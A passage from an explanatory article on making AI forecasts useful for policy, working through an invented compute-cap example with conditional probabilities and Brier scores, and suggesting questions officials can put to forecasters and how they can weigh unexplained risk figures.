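| Policy assumption | AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | How much delay would break the assumption |
| Outcome without the action | 60% by January 2030 | A figure that allows for other delays |
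| Outcome with the action | Nothing | A figure for a named policy |
| Probability of the action | Nothing | Halstead's own estimate |
| Prediction | Nothing | A figure that combines the possible futures |
| Scoring | Nothing | A rule for each figure |

To illustrate a complete version, suppose the proposed action is a law that caps the computing power companies can use to train AI. Suppose also that whether Congress passes the cap doesn't depend on how fast AI is advancing. The figures below are invented, except for the 60%.

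| What happens before 2030 | Chance | Chance that AI takes over coding by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows AI down | 55% | 60% |
| Congress passes the cap | 30% | 35% |
| Something else slows AI down | 15% | 50% |

The prediction is 0.55 × 60% + 0.30 × 35% + 0.15 × 50% = 51%. Without the cap, the chance is (0.55 × 60% + 0.15 × 50%) / 0.70, or about 58%. This is slightly below 60% because something else might slow AI down. The cap therefore lowers the chance by 23 percentage points, to 35%.

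The scoring rule should define in advance what counts as a slowdown. For example, Halstead could say that pauses adding up to less than three months at the leading company don't count. The 60% forecast would then still apply despite OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, which totaled about 25 days. Without such a rule, a forecaster could blame any failed forecast on a slowdown.

Suppose Congress passes the cap and AI hasn't taken over coding by January 2030. The 51% prediction gets a Brier score of 0.51² ≈ 0.26, and the 35% forecast gets 0.35² ≈ 0.12. The 60% forecast is void, so neither Halstead nor critics can count it as a success or a failure. If instead nothing slows AI down and it still hasn't taken over coding by then, the 60% forecast scores 0.60² = 0.36 and the 35% forecast is void.

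Halstead could also forecast something that people can check sooner, before a cap is likely to take effect. Kokotajlo's central estimates in the same update imply that AI would make software engineers about three times as fast by mid-January 2027, up from twice as fast in August. The forecast would have to specify how to measure the speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times in an April survey, while a study by the evaluator METR found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

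### When a forecast comes without a label

Officials will often have to use forecasts that don't meet this standard. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. A senator who hears a date or a percentage in testimony can ask about it during the hearing.

The most useful question a senator can ask is what the forecaster has assumed about the senator's own decision. The senator can then ask what the figure would be if the law passed and everything else stayed the same. A forecaster who has never considered these questions may still know useful things about the danger, but can't say how much the law would reduce it.

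It also helps to ask what should happen within a year if the forecaster is right. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argued on the Harvard panel that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about. An official who needs a forecast for a particular decision could therefore commission one worded for that decision.

If the forecaster isn't available, the official can check whether the law is worth passing under each plausible reading of the number. Suppose a report gives a 10% risk with no explanation, and the official believes that the law would remove five-sixths of whatever risk there is. If 10% is the risk without the law, the law prevents about $8 billion of expected harm. If 10% already allows for the law's 80% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, the law prevents $25 billion. A law that costs $5 billion is worth passing on either reading. One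 that costs $10 billion is worth passing only on the second, so the official needs to find out what the 10% means before deciding.
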